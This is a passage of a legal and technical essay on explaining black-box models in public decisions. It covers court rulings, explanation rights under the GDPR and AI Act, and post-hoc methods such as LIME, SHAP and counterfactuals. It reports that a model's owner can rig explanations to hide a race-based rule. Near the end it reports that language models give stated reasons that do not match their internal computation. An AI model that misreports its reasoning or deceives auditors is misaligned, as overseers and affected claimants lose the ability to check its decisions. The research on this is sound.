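Whether the judgment amounts to a ban on black-box models is in dispute. Gerards calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and takes it to mean that agencies may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Christian Thönnes, in Verfassungsblog's *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), rejects the idea that the Court prohibited self-learning algorithms altogether. In his reading it excluded systems that change their criteria without human review, systems too opaque for an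 effective remedy, or both. He accepted that this might cover most of the AI software of 2022. But an agency could get round it with software that gave satisfactory reasons for its matches, or with a training process in which people intervened along the way. (Whether any method can supply such reasons for a deep network is a technical question, and the Court did not go into it.)

How far the ruling reaches depends largely on which of the two paragraphs is relied on. Paragraph 194 interprets one word in one directive. A welfare statute may not contain that word, and a frozen network, which no longer learns, would satisfy it anyway. Paragraph 195 rests on a Charter right that applies wherever public bodies implement EU law, and a frozen network is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. But the Court wrote only that opacity "may" deprive people of a remedy, which suggests that an agency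 could try to show that it had not.

The most criticised part of the judgment is the Court's reliance on human review to catch mistakes. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), point out that offenders are so rare among passengers that false matches will almost certainly far outnumber true ones. If ten million passengers included 100 offenders, software that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still produce about 10,000 false matches, or roughly a hundred for every real one. Officers may defer to the software too readily, or accept only the matches that fit their own prejudices. Gerards adds that criteria drawn from officers' experience can be as stigmatising as those a machine finds. She thinks the requirements for documentation, clear review criteria and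 access for courts protect people better than the human check does.

### Police databases in Germany

On 16 February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on statutes in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run automated analyses across their databases. Police in Hesse had been doing so for several years with a platform built on software from the US company Palantir. Police files hold data on suspects, victims, witnesses and people who reported something, and the software could link any of them to a case.

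The court held that the Hesse and Hamburg statutes both violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use data about them. The statutes allowed the police to run very intrusive analyses to prevent crime without first requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once and let Hesse's remain in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

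The court considered learning systems because it measured how intrusive an analysis is partly by its method. A search that finds every file containing a certain name intrudes less than software that develops its own patterns of suspicion. The judges warned that a system might, as it learns, move so far from its original programming that people could hardly trace its results and the state risked losing control of it. The more room a statute leaves for such methods, the stronger the grounds and safeguards it must require.

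The German court did not rule against either statute because of opacity, and Hesse's platform was not a self-learning system, so the court's warning is best read as guidance for future legislation. The warning also differs in kind from the French and EU rulings. The French Council considered whether an agency could explain a decision, and the EU Court considered whether a passenger could challenge one. The German court treated poor traceability as one of several factors that make surveillance more serious. Under that approach, a legislature might permit a black-box model to help avert a grave danger but forbid its use in shoplifting cases.

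### When someone withholds the explanation

An older EU case shows how courts treat an unexplained result when the reasons exist elsewhere. Spain refused a visa and entry to two Algerian nationals married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a database that European border authorities share. The alerts contained no reasons. As Biltgen recounts, the EU Court ruled in 2006 that Spain had broken EU law. Family members of EU citizens have a right of entry unless they pose a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. The Spanish authorities had to check whether these two did, and could have asked Germany for the missing information. An official who receives a score of 0.83 from a black-box model has nobody to ask for the reasons, but she can still look for grounds herself, as the Court required of Spain.

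American courts have dealt mainly with models whose workings are trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the appeal of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to challenge the score's accuracy and to have a sentence based on his own case.

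The court ruled against him, noting that he could check the answers about himself that went into the tool and that the judge had other grounds for the same sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that it relies on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

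Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that compared their students' test results with the results it predicted, and teachers could lose their jobs over poor ratings. The supplier treated the software as a trade secret, and even the district could not recalculate a score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and let their due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that the company could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. He rejected a separate claim that the model was irrational. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

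The two courts differed partly because the scores were used differently. In Wisconsin the score was one of several considerations in a judge's reasoned sentence, while in Houston it could be the main ground for losing a job. Both cases were about whether a person could check a result. Disclosure helps a great deal with that, as it did when a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of DNA software in *State v. Pickett* (2021). With a deep network, an expert who had the weights and the claimant's 300 entries could rerun the calculation and confirm the 0.83. Publishing the weights could therefore meet much of the Houston teachers' complaint, but the network would remain a black box because people could verify that a score was correctly calculated without understanding why it was high.

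The best-known European case of this type, decided by the District Court of The Hague in 2020, concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society organisations and two private citizens sued the state. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI used no deep learning or self-learning. The judges replied that they could not verify this and that the statute did not rule out such methods.

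The court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. People did not learn that the system had flagged them, and neither they nor the court could check whether it unfairly picked out poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. The judges accepted that a risk report significantly affects a person even though it does not change their legal position. They relied on the principle that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The European Court of Human Rights' *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2025) opens with the same principle. The Dutch government did not appeal.

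In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found South Africa's system for awarding a monthly relief grant unconstitutional, even though its rules were easy to explain. The grant, worth a few hundred rand, is for unemployed adults, who could apply only online. Software checked applicants against government databases and looked for money coming into their bank accounts, including gifts or loans from relatives. People it rejected could appeal but could not submit new evidence. The court found that these arrangements shut out people who were entitled to the grant. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends a court's orders under South African law. An applicant could know exactly why the software had rejected her and still be unable to correct the decision. Being allowed to submit evidence, such as a letter from a relative who had lent her money, might have helped her where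 no explanation method would have.

### Who can demand an explanation

Legislation gives affected people several rights to an explanation. The table covers four sets of rules that a claimant in Europe might use.

| Rule | Who may ask | What the agency must tell them | Is advice to an official covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences | Only if the official draws strongly on it |
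| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to a decision with such effects, based on a listed high-risk AI system, who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| French code on relations between the public and the administration | A person subject to an individual decision based on algorithmic processing | How far the algorithm contributed, the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights applied to her, and the operations performed | Yes |
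| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No, if the official's involvement is meaningful |

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards for the person's interests. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the outcome. For years lawyers argued over whether she could also demand an explanation, because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the regulation mentions that right only in Recital 71, part of its introductory text. Two judgments about private credit scores have largely answered the question.

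SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score that led a bank to refuse her a loan. It told her the score and the broad principles of its method, but would not disclose the specific data or their weights. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the GDPR by splitting a decision between them. They noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

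The same reasoning could apply to a public body. If caseworkers nearly always suspend payments after a high score, the score probably counts as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need evidence that its officials regularly depart from the scores. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a model that only selects files for an investigator to open. A court would have to decide whether a flag like Amsterdam's, which could lead to a home visit, affects a person as seriously as losing a loan. The Hague court's view of SyRI suggests that it does, but that court was applying a different law.

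The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit rating was particularly high. A Vienna court asked the EU Court what she was entitled to know. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, might be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet invokes a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs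 her interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy.

A printout of the network's 2.3 million weights would therefore be inadequate in law as well as in practice. But the judgment also requires the explanation to be simple and to describe what actually happened, and these requirements are hard to satisfy together when the model is complex. A three-line points table meets both, but any account of a deep network that is short enough to read will leave out most of the calculation. The Court did not specify how much inaccuracy is acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that even an accurate account of what drove a result means little to someone who can do nothing with it, such as dispute the decision or get an error put right.

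The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further in one respect. Article 86, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, covers any decision that a body takes "on the basis of" the output of a listed high-risk system, so the right to an explanation still applies when an official signs off on the decision. Annex III lists these systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits and many used in policing, migration, education and the courts. It is debatable whether the list includes a model that only selects welfare claims for inspection. A hand-written formula such as DUO's is probably not covered, since the Act is not meant to apply to rules defined only by people.

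*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the GDPR's provisions as more technical and seemingly more limited than the AI Act's. The AI Act may nonetheless require less explanation of the model itself. An agency could tell the claimant that a risk score led an investigator to open her file, and that the agency suspended her payments because her account also appeared on another claim. This would arguably state the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It would be an honest justification, but it wouldn't explain why the score was high.

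It is uncertain when people can start using Article 86. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but that July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading the right has existed since August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. An agency could therefore respond to a request by arguing that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

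Older systems may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A welfare agency that installed its network in 2025 and never altered it could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it until then. A claimant could reply that the extra time was meant for technical requirements such as testing and documentation, and that an agency does not need new standards to tell her what it did.

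France has the most specific duty of the four. Its code requires an agency to give the parameters and weights as applied to the person's situation, whether the algorithm decided or only contributed. An agency could copy the points table straight into its letter to the person. For a deep network, it would have to choose between a useless list of parameters and weights and a summary, and the code does not specify which is preferable. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that does not mention the algorithm has been void. There are exceptions, including one for the investigation and prevention of offences, which an agency could invoke for a fraud model.

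University admissions became another exception. French universities could keep secret the local algorithms they used to help rank applicants, and a students' union challenged this before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The Council allowed the secrecy, which protected the confidentiality of the selection panels' deliberations. But it required each university to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it had used and the extent to which it had relied on algorithms.

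The United Kingdom has moved towards permitting automated decisions. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, is one of the provisions that replaced the general prohibition inherited from the EU, although tight limits remain for sensitive data. An agency may now let software take a significant decision alone if it gives the person "information about the decision", lets her make representations, provides human intervention on request, and allows her to contest the outcome. The quoted phrase is vaguer than the EU wording. She can still use the UK's version of Article 15 to ask about the logic involved, but British courts are not bound by *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which were decided after the country left the EU.

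The rules also require anyone assessing whether human involvement was "meaningful" to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder for an agency to avoid the rules by having a clerk approve a list of scores. But it does not give a claimant any right under Article 22C when an official has studied both her file and the score.

### What an agency may do with a black-box model

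None of these rulings or statutes bans deep learning from public decisions outright. The clearest prohibitions apply to systems that change their own criteria without supervision. A French agency may not let such a system decide alone, and a European police unit may not use one to screen air passengers. The GDPR also bars agencies from leaving a serious decision entirely to software without a legal basis and safeguards, though a legislature can often provide both.

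The law permits most uses on conditions, usually including human involvement. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), for example, the EU Court allowed governments facing a serious threat to national security to run automated analyses of everyone's phone and internet metadata for a limited time. It required reliable, non-discriminatory criteria and independent review of the authorisation. Someone also had to re-examine each positive result by non-automated means before taking any measure against the individual. The judges did not explain how an officer can re-examine a result whose grounds she cannot see. In practice she would have to investigate the person afresh, using the result only as a starting point.

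The law has not settled several of the hardest questions. The French and EU judgments can both be read to allow a frozen deep network or to exclude it. No general rule fixes how much an official must do before a decision counts as her own. It is also unclear whether sound reasons found later can justify an opaque choice of whom to investigate. Ordinary administrative law still applies while these questions remain open. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, stress that public decisions must still meet requirements of legality and accountability however fast the technology changes.

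Individual rights to an explanation also do little for a claimant who suspects discrimination, because they cover only her own case. For wider checks, Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights obtain the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work. The 2026 amendments clarified that these bodies should send their requests to the authorities that supervise AI systems. With the documentation, an equality body could look for unequal treatment across thousands of claims, if the agency has kept records that show it.

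## Can an explanation be computed after the decision?

A deep network's weights explain little when printed, so an agency that uses one would probably turn to a post-hoc explanation, which separate software computes after the model has produced its output. The EU Court has suggested that one type, the counterfactual, might satisfy data protection law. The most common methods run altered versions of a person's data through the model, record the scores and summarise the pattern, so they need no access to the inside of the model.

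These methods are easy to check by hand on a model much smaller than the welfare agency's network. This model scores each claim using two facts about it and flags any claim that scores above 0.7.

| Facts about the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither a shared account nor a recent move | 0.1 |
| Recent move only | 0.1 |
| Shared account only | 0.3 |
| Shared account and recent move | 0.8 |

The claimant has a shared account and moved recently, so she scores 0.8. In this model, a recent move affects the score only if the account is shared.

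### LIME: a simple formula near one claim

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published the LIME software in 2016. It relies on the fact that a short enough piece of a curve looks almost straight. A simple formula may therefore describe a model well near one claim even if it is useless elsewhere.

1. It makes many altered copies of the claim, for example one without the recent move.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the score.
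3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies that resemble the original.
4. It looks for the linear formula g that comes closest to the model f, counting errors on heavily weighted copies most. In symbols, it minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where z is a copy and π(z) its weight.
5. It reports the largest coefficients in g as the factors behind the score.

The four rows of the table are the only possible copies for the two-fact model. If the software weights them equally, the best formula adds 0.45 for a shared account and 0.25 for a recent move. If it ignores the copy with neither fact, because it differs most from her claim, the formula adds 0.70 and 0.50. Whoever runs LIME has to decide what counts as near, and the explanation depends on that decision.

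### SHAP: dividing the score among the facts

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the gap between the claimant's score and the average score, and the members are the facts about her. The software adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected score changes when each one joins. The value for fact j is

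φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of facts and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In the most common version, v(S) is the average score when the facts in S keep her values and the others take values from the agency's data. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before j.

Suppose that 10 percent of claims have a shared account, 20 percent have a recent move, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 0.13. It becomes 0.40 if only the shared account is fixed, 0.17 if only the move is fixed, and 0.80 with both. Each fact comes first in half the orderings, which gives

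- shared account: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.13) + (0.80 − 0.17)] = 0.45
- recent move: ½ × [(0.17 − 0.13) + (0.80 − 0.40)] = 0.22

The two values add up to 0.67, the gap between her 0.80 and the average of 0.13. SHAP values always add up this way, which is part of their appeal.

Shapley values are also easy to misread. If the claimant had not moved, her score would have been 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the agency would not have flagged her. She might assume from the move's value of 0.22 that her score would have fallen by only that much. The 0.22 is the move's average effect over different starting points, including claims without a shared account, for which a move changes nothing. With 300 facts, the formula also has 2²⁹⁹ terms for each fact, so software usually has to estimate the values.

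### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, in which software looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would alter the decision. If x₀ is the person's data, v is a change to it and c(x) is the decision for data x, the software finds the smallest v for which c(x₀ + v) differs from c(x₀).

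The claimant has two counterfactuals. She would have scored 0.3 without the recent move, and 0.1 without the shared account. Which change is smaller depends on how the software compares a change of address with a change of bank account. The second counterfactual may be more useful to her, because she cannot undo the move but may be able to show that a clerk mistyped the account number. Some versions therefore search only for changes that a person could make.

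A counterfactual has an advantage over the other two methods because anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running the altered claim. But it shows only how the model decides that one altered claim, and the claimant may want to draw wider conclusions from it.

### Disagreement, manipulation and impossibility

LIME and SHAP gave different figures for the same claim, though neither miscalculated. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows why such disagreements are common. Eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, fit a simpler function to the model near one point. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often got conflicting explanations and had no principled way to choose between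 them.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model's owner can rig the explanations these two methods give for its decisions. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these cases. They built a model that judged real defendants purely by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever the detector flagged a case as artificial. LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless feature instead of race. The trick also worked on SHAP, though less reliably.

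An agency that can choose the explanation method and its settings can select the least embarrassing account without such an elaborate trick. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties. People usually ask for an explanation because they want to dispute a decision, so the party that provides it has an interest in what it shows. Outsiders also have no correct explanation to compare it with.

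In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that an independent auditor who collects decisions and explanations from many people and looks for contradictions between them may need an enormous number of cases, especially when the model uses many facts about each person. If each explanation applies only to people very similar to the one who received it, the auditor will rarely find two people covered by the same explanation, and a provider could invent explanations without being caught.

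Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a different kind of limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their result covers methods such as SHAP, where the values given to the features add up to the model's score. If two models are added together, these methods also give the sum of the two explanations. For many types of model, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds when a feature changes. They recommended deciding first what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better. Reporters tested Rotterdam's model in much the same way.

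### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on such explanations that applies even when an agency is honest, has no reason to manipulate them, and can compute every value exactly.

Suppose an agency flags scores of 0.5 or more. Let u be the change in an applicant's monthly income, in thousands of euros, so that u = 0 is her present income. For small changes, the agency's model might follow either of these formulas:

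f(u) = 0.6 + 0.1u

g(u) = 0.6 + 0.1u − 5u²

At u = 0, f and g both give a score of 0.6 and have a slope of 0.1. A gradient explanation, which reports the slope of the score at a person's own data, is therefore the same for both. If she earns 200 euros more, u = 0.2. Her score is then 0.62 under f, and the agency still flags her, but 0.42 under g, and it does not. Judging by the slope, income hardly matters, which is right for f but badly wrong for g, and she has no way to tell which one the agency uses.

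Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let F be the set of all models the agency might be using, given what the applicant already knows. Some of them give her the score she received, and these form a smaller set, F_predict. Some of those would also produce the explanation she received, and they form a still smaller set, F_explain. The explanation is informative if F_explain allows less varied behaviour than F_predict:

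Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. Suppose we draw n people at random, toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and check how closely the best-fitting model in the set F can match the labels. Rₙ(F) is the average of the largest value that (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) can reach for any model h in F. If the set can match any labels, we learn nothing about how the agency's model treats those n people from knowing that it belongs to the set.

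This standard is stricter in one respect than requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model. "You scored 0.6 because the model gave you 0.6" is faithful, but it does not help the applicant rule out any more models.

The proof for gradient explanations resembles the example. It starts with a model that gives the applicant her score and matches the coin-tossed labels as well as possible. It then changes the model only within a tiny area around her data, so that the slope at her data matches the explanation. None of the n people is inside that area, so the model matches their labels as well as before. If F includes every differentiable function (roughly, every smooth curve or surface), this change is always possible, so the explanation is uninformative.

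SHAP does no better, even though it draws on the whole dataset. Its values for the applicant depend only on the average score and the scores of cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n people in a tiny region that avoids all those cases, so it can match any labels and still produce the required SHAP values.

The same paper covers anchors, short rules such as "most claims with a shared account and a recent move get a flag". The results for all four methods follow the same pattern.

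| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | The slope is limited everywhere and changes slowly, at least in a stated region around the person |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that gives some nearby case with a different result | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer case has a different result |
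| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |

A guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest case with a different result covers a whole region, because everyone closer to the applicant than that case must get the same decision as the applicant. Ordinary software cannot offer this guarantee, since it stops when it finds a nearby case with a different result and does not prove that no other is nearer.

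Collecting more explanations does not help if each is uninformative. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further assurances, it is hard to imagine these methods being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses of AI.

Even a claimant who wants to know only about her own decision, and has no interest in reconstructing the model, needs an explanation that has implications for other cases. Without them, it could not help her work out what to change or see whether the agency treated someone else differently. The explanation methods themselves also work by testing the model on other cases.

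A more serious reservation is that the theorem does not carry over directly to practice. The proofs allow the agency's model to be almost any function, but a trained network may be fairly smooth, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that some accurate image classifiers have little curvature. Their definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small, as information. Rotterdam's 500 short trees, combined into one, could make a tree up to 4,500 questions deep. SHAP is informative in principle for a tree with that limit, but the limit is far too loose to help a welfare recipient. The theorem therefore shows that a person who receives a SHAP result needs to know something more about the model before she can rely on it, but not that a given result is misleading.

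### What a guarantee adds

An agency can supply some of that missing knowledge by checking how quickly an explanation changes around a person's data. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it changes by at most δ per unit of distance within a distance r of that data. Suppose the agency guarantees this for the applicant's slope of 0.1, with r = 0.2 and δ = 1. At u = 0.2, her score can then differ from the straight-line figure of 0.62 by at most ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02. Her score must therefore be between 0.60 and 0.64, so an extra 200 euros would not change the decision. The agency could not truthfully give this guarantee for g, because its slope changes by 10 per unit.

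Most people would need such guarantees in ordinary language. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant aged 32 with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she needs $14,000 in her account. She gets a better-paid job, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. Her age and income have changed along with her savings, and the original counterfactual did not cover that combination, so a complex model might reject her again even though she did what the bank suggested.

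Their remedy is to attach a card to each explanation that states how far it holds. In one example, based on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a current account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the outcome. The provider has to work out these limits, so the applicant doesn't need to guess them.

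But the model in that example is a single decision tree, so software can read the limits of each region from its branches. This is much harder for a deep network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of networks like the welfare agency's is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Software can do it for some networks, but an agency could still have no useful guarantee to print on the card.

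### What the law needs and what the software produces

Explanations must meet different requirements in different areas of law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived requirements from data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of these areas, especially because the methods give too little assurance that an explanation is correct and seldom indicate how much confidence it deserves.

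American credit law fits the software's output more closely, because it requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a list of the largest factors at least has the right form. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the US consumer finance regulator said in 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from this duty. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, so a lender may have to give reasons even if it has no reliable way of finding them.

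In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to match explainable AI (XAI) methods to legal duties systematically. They identified the properties the Act's provisions call for and scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on each property. They then combined the scores into a figure for each provision, including Article 86, the right to an explanation. Their scores for LIME, SHAP and DiCE (a counterfactual method) differ widely.

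| Property | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that influenced the output | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves out no factor that did | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A score of 1 in the third row is a serious drawback for a public body, since two claimants with nearly identical files might receive quite different advice. The scores are expert judgements that rank the methods against each other. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them after reading the research. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

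SHAP can score highly despite the theorem because a faithful explanation is not necessarily informative. SHAP values can be exactly correct Shapley values and still not show how the model would treat the claimant if her income rose. The 5s also apply only to exact values, which an agency with 300 facts per claim would usually have to approximate. Given Slack's experiment, the 4 for resisting manipulation seems too high.

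Łukasz Górski thinks that even a technically perfect explanation would not serve the law's purpose. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, which deals mainly with credit scoring, he argues that methods like SHAP describe how a system reached its output, whereas a person needs the facts, the rules and an argument connecting them. He compares a bank that relies on a score to a Polish court that relies on an expert. The court may nearly always follow the expert, but it has to do more in its judgment than report the expert's view. He also cites studies in which lawyers read a text with the passages that had most influenced a model marked. They were unsure how to interpret the markings, which did not resemble the arguments and evidence they were used to.

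His argument is stronger for a welfare agency, because the agency may act only on statutory grounds. "Your shared account added 0.45 to your score" does not identify a provision or establish that the account is shared. "Your recent move added 0.22" may refer to something the statute bars the agency from holding against anyone. An official who finds a lawful ground can write a proper letter without any SHAP values.

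Lawyers draw opposite conclusions from this gap. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes legal rights to explanation as reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that a black-box system could plausibly provide an explanation if the law requires justificatory reasoning and the test is whether the explanation could pass for a human official's. That test would still miss discrimination in the score itself.

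### What a partial explanation can still do

Post-hoc methods can be useful without giving a complete account. Górski criticises them but accepts that they can help a person understand a result, contest it or find out what to do next. If a list of the largest factors includes a shared bank account, a claimant who shares her account with nobody will notice the mistake at once, whether the factor's true contribution was 0.45 or 0.70. If the list shows that her age raised her score, that could give her lawyer a reason to demand proper tests.

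Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP result is challenging not the model but an approximation of it, produced by different software using different logic. The objection is a good one if that person wants to argue that the model weighs facts wrongly, but it matters much less if the model was given a wrong fact, because they can prove the error from their bank statements.

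The greater danger in that situation is that the list omits the incorrect entry, so she never thinks to check it. An agency can avoid this by giving her all the data it holds about her claim. If she reports a mistake, the agency can run the corrected claim through the model to get an exact new score. It should also review any action it took because of the old score, since a better score won't automatically restore payments that an official has suspended.

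Advice on reapplying is less reliable, because the model may respond unexpectedly to other changes in the application, and the agency may replace the model before the applicant returns. The agency could solve both problems by promising to honour the advice for a fixed period, whatever the model's output, provided the law allows the result. Such a promise would suit a discretionary grant or permit better than a fraud check, where an honest claimant has nothing to correct and advice on lowering a score would help a dishonest one just as much.

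## Can the reasons of a language model be read from its text or its insides?

A person has to put a SHAP value for a shared bank account into words, but a language model can write its own explanation. Suppose the welfare agency gives a language model the claimant's file and asks for a recommendation. The model returns "suspend", followed by a paragraph explaining that the account on her form also appears on another open claim and citing the regulation that allows a suspension. That paragraph could have little to do with why the model produced "suspend", even if it is legally sound and looks like the letter the law requires.

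### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, a network with billions of weights calculates how likely every possible next piece is, the software picks one, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. If the recommendation comes first, the calculation that produced "suspend" is finished before the first word of the reasons appears. The model then generates the reasons as a likely continuation of text that ends in "suspend". Developers mostly train models to write text that people rate highly and to give correct answers, and neither kind of training directly rewards reasons that match the earlier calculation.

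*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple case in which a model's explanation of its answer did not match its internal computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But inside the network, one group of units had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5.

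Reasoning models, a newer type, write out their working at length before they answer. The working becomes part of the text that the answer depends on, so it can be a cause of the answer, but it can also omit other causes. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look like principled reasoning while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern.

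### Planting a hint and looking for it

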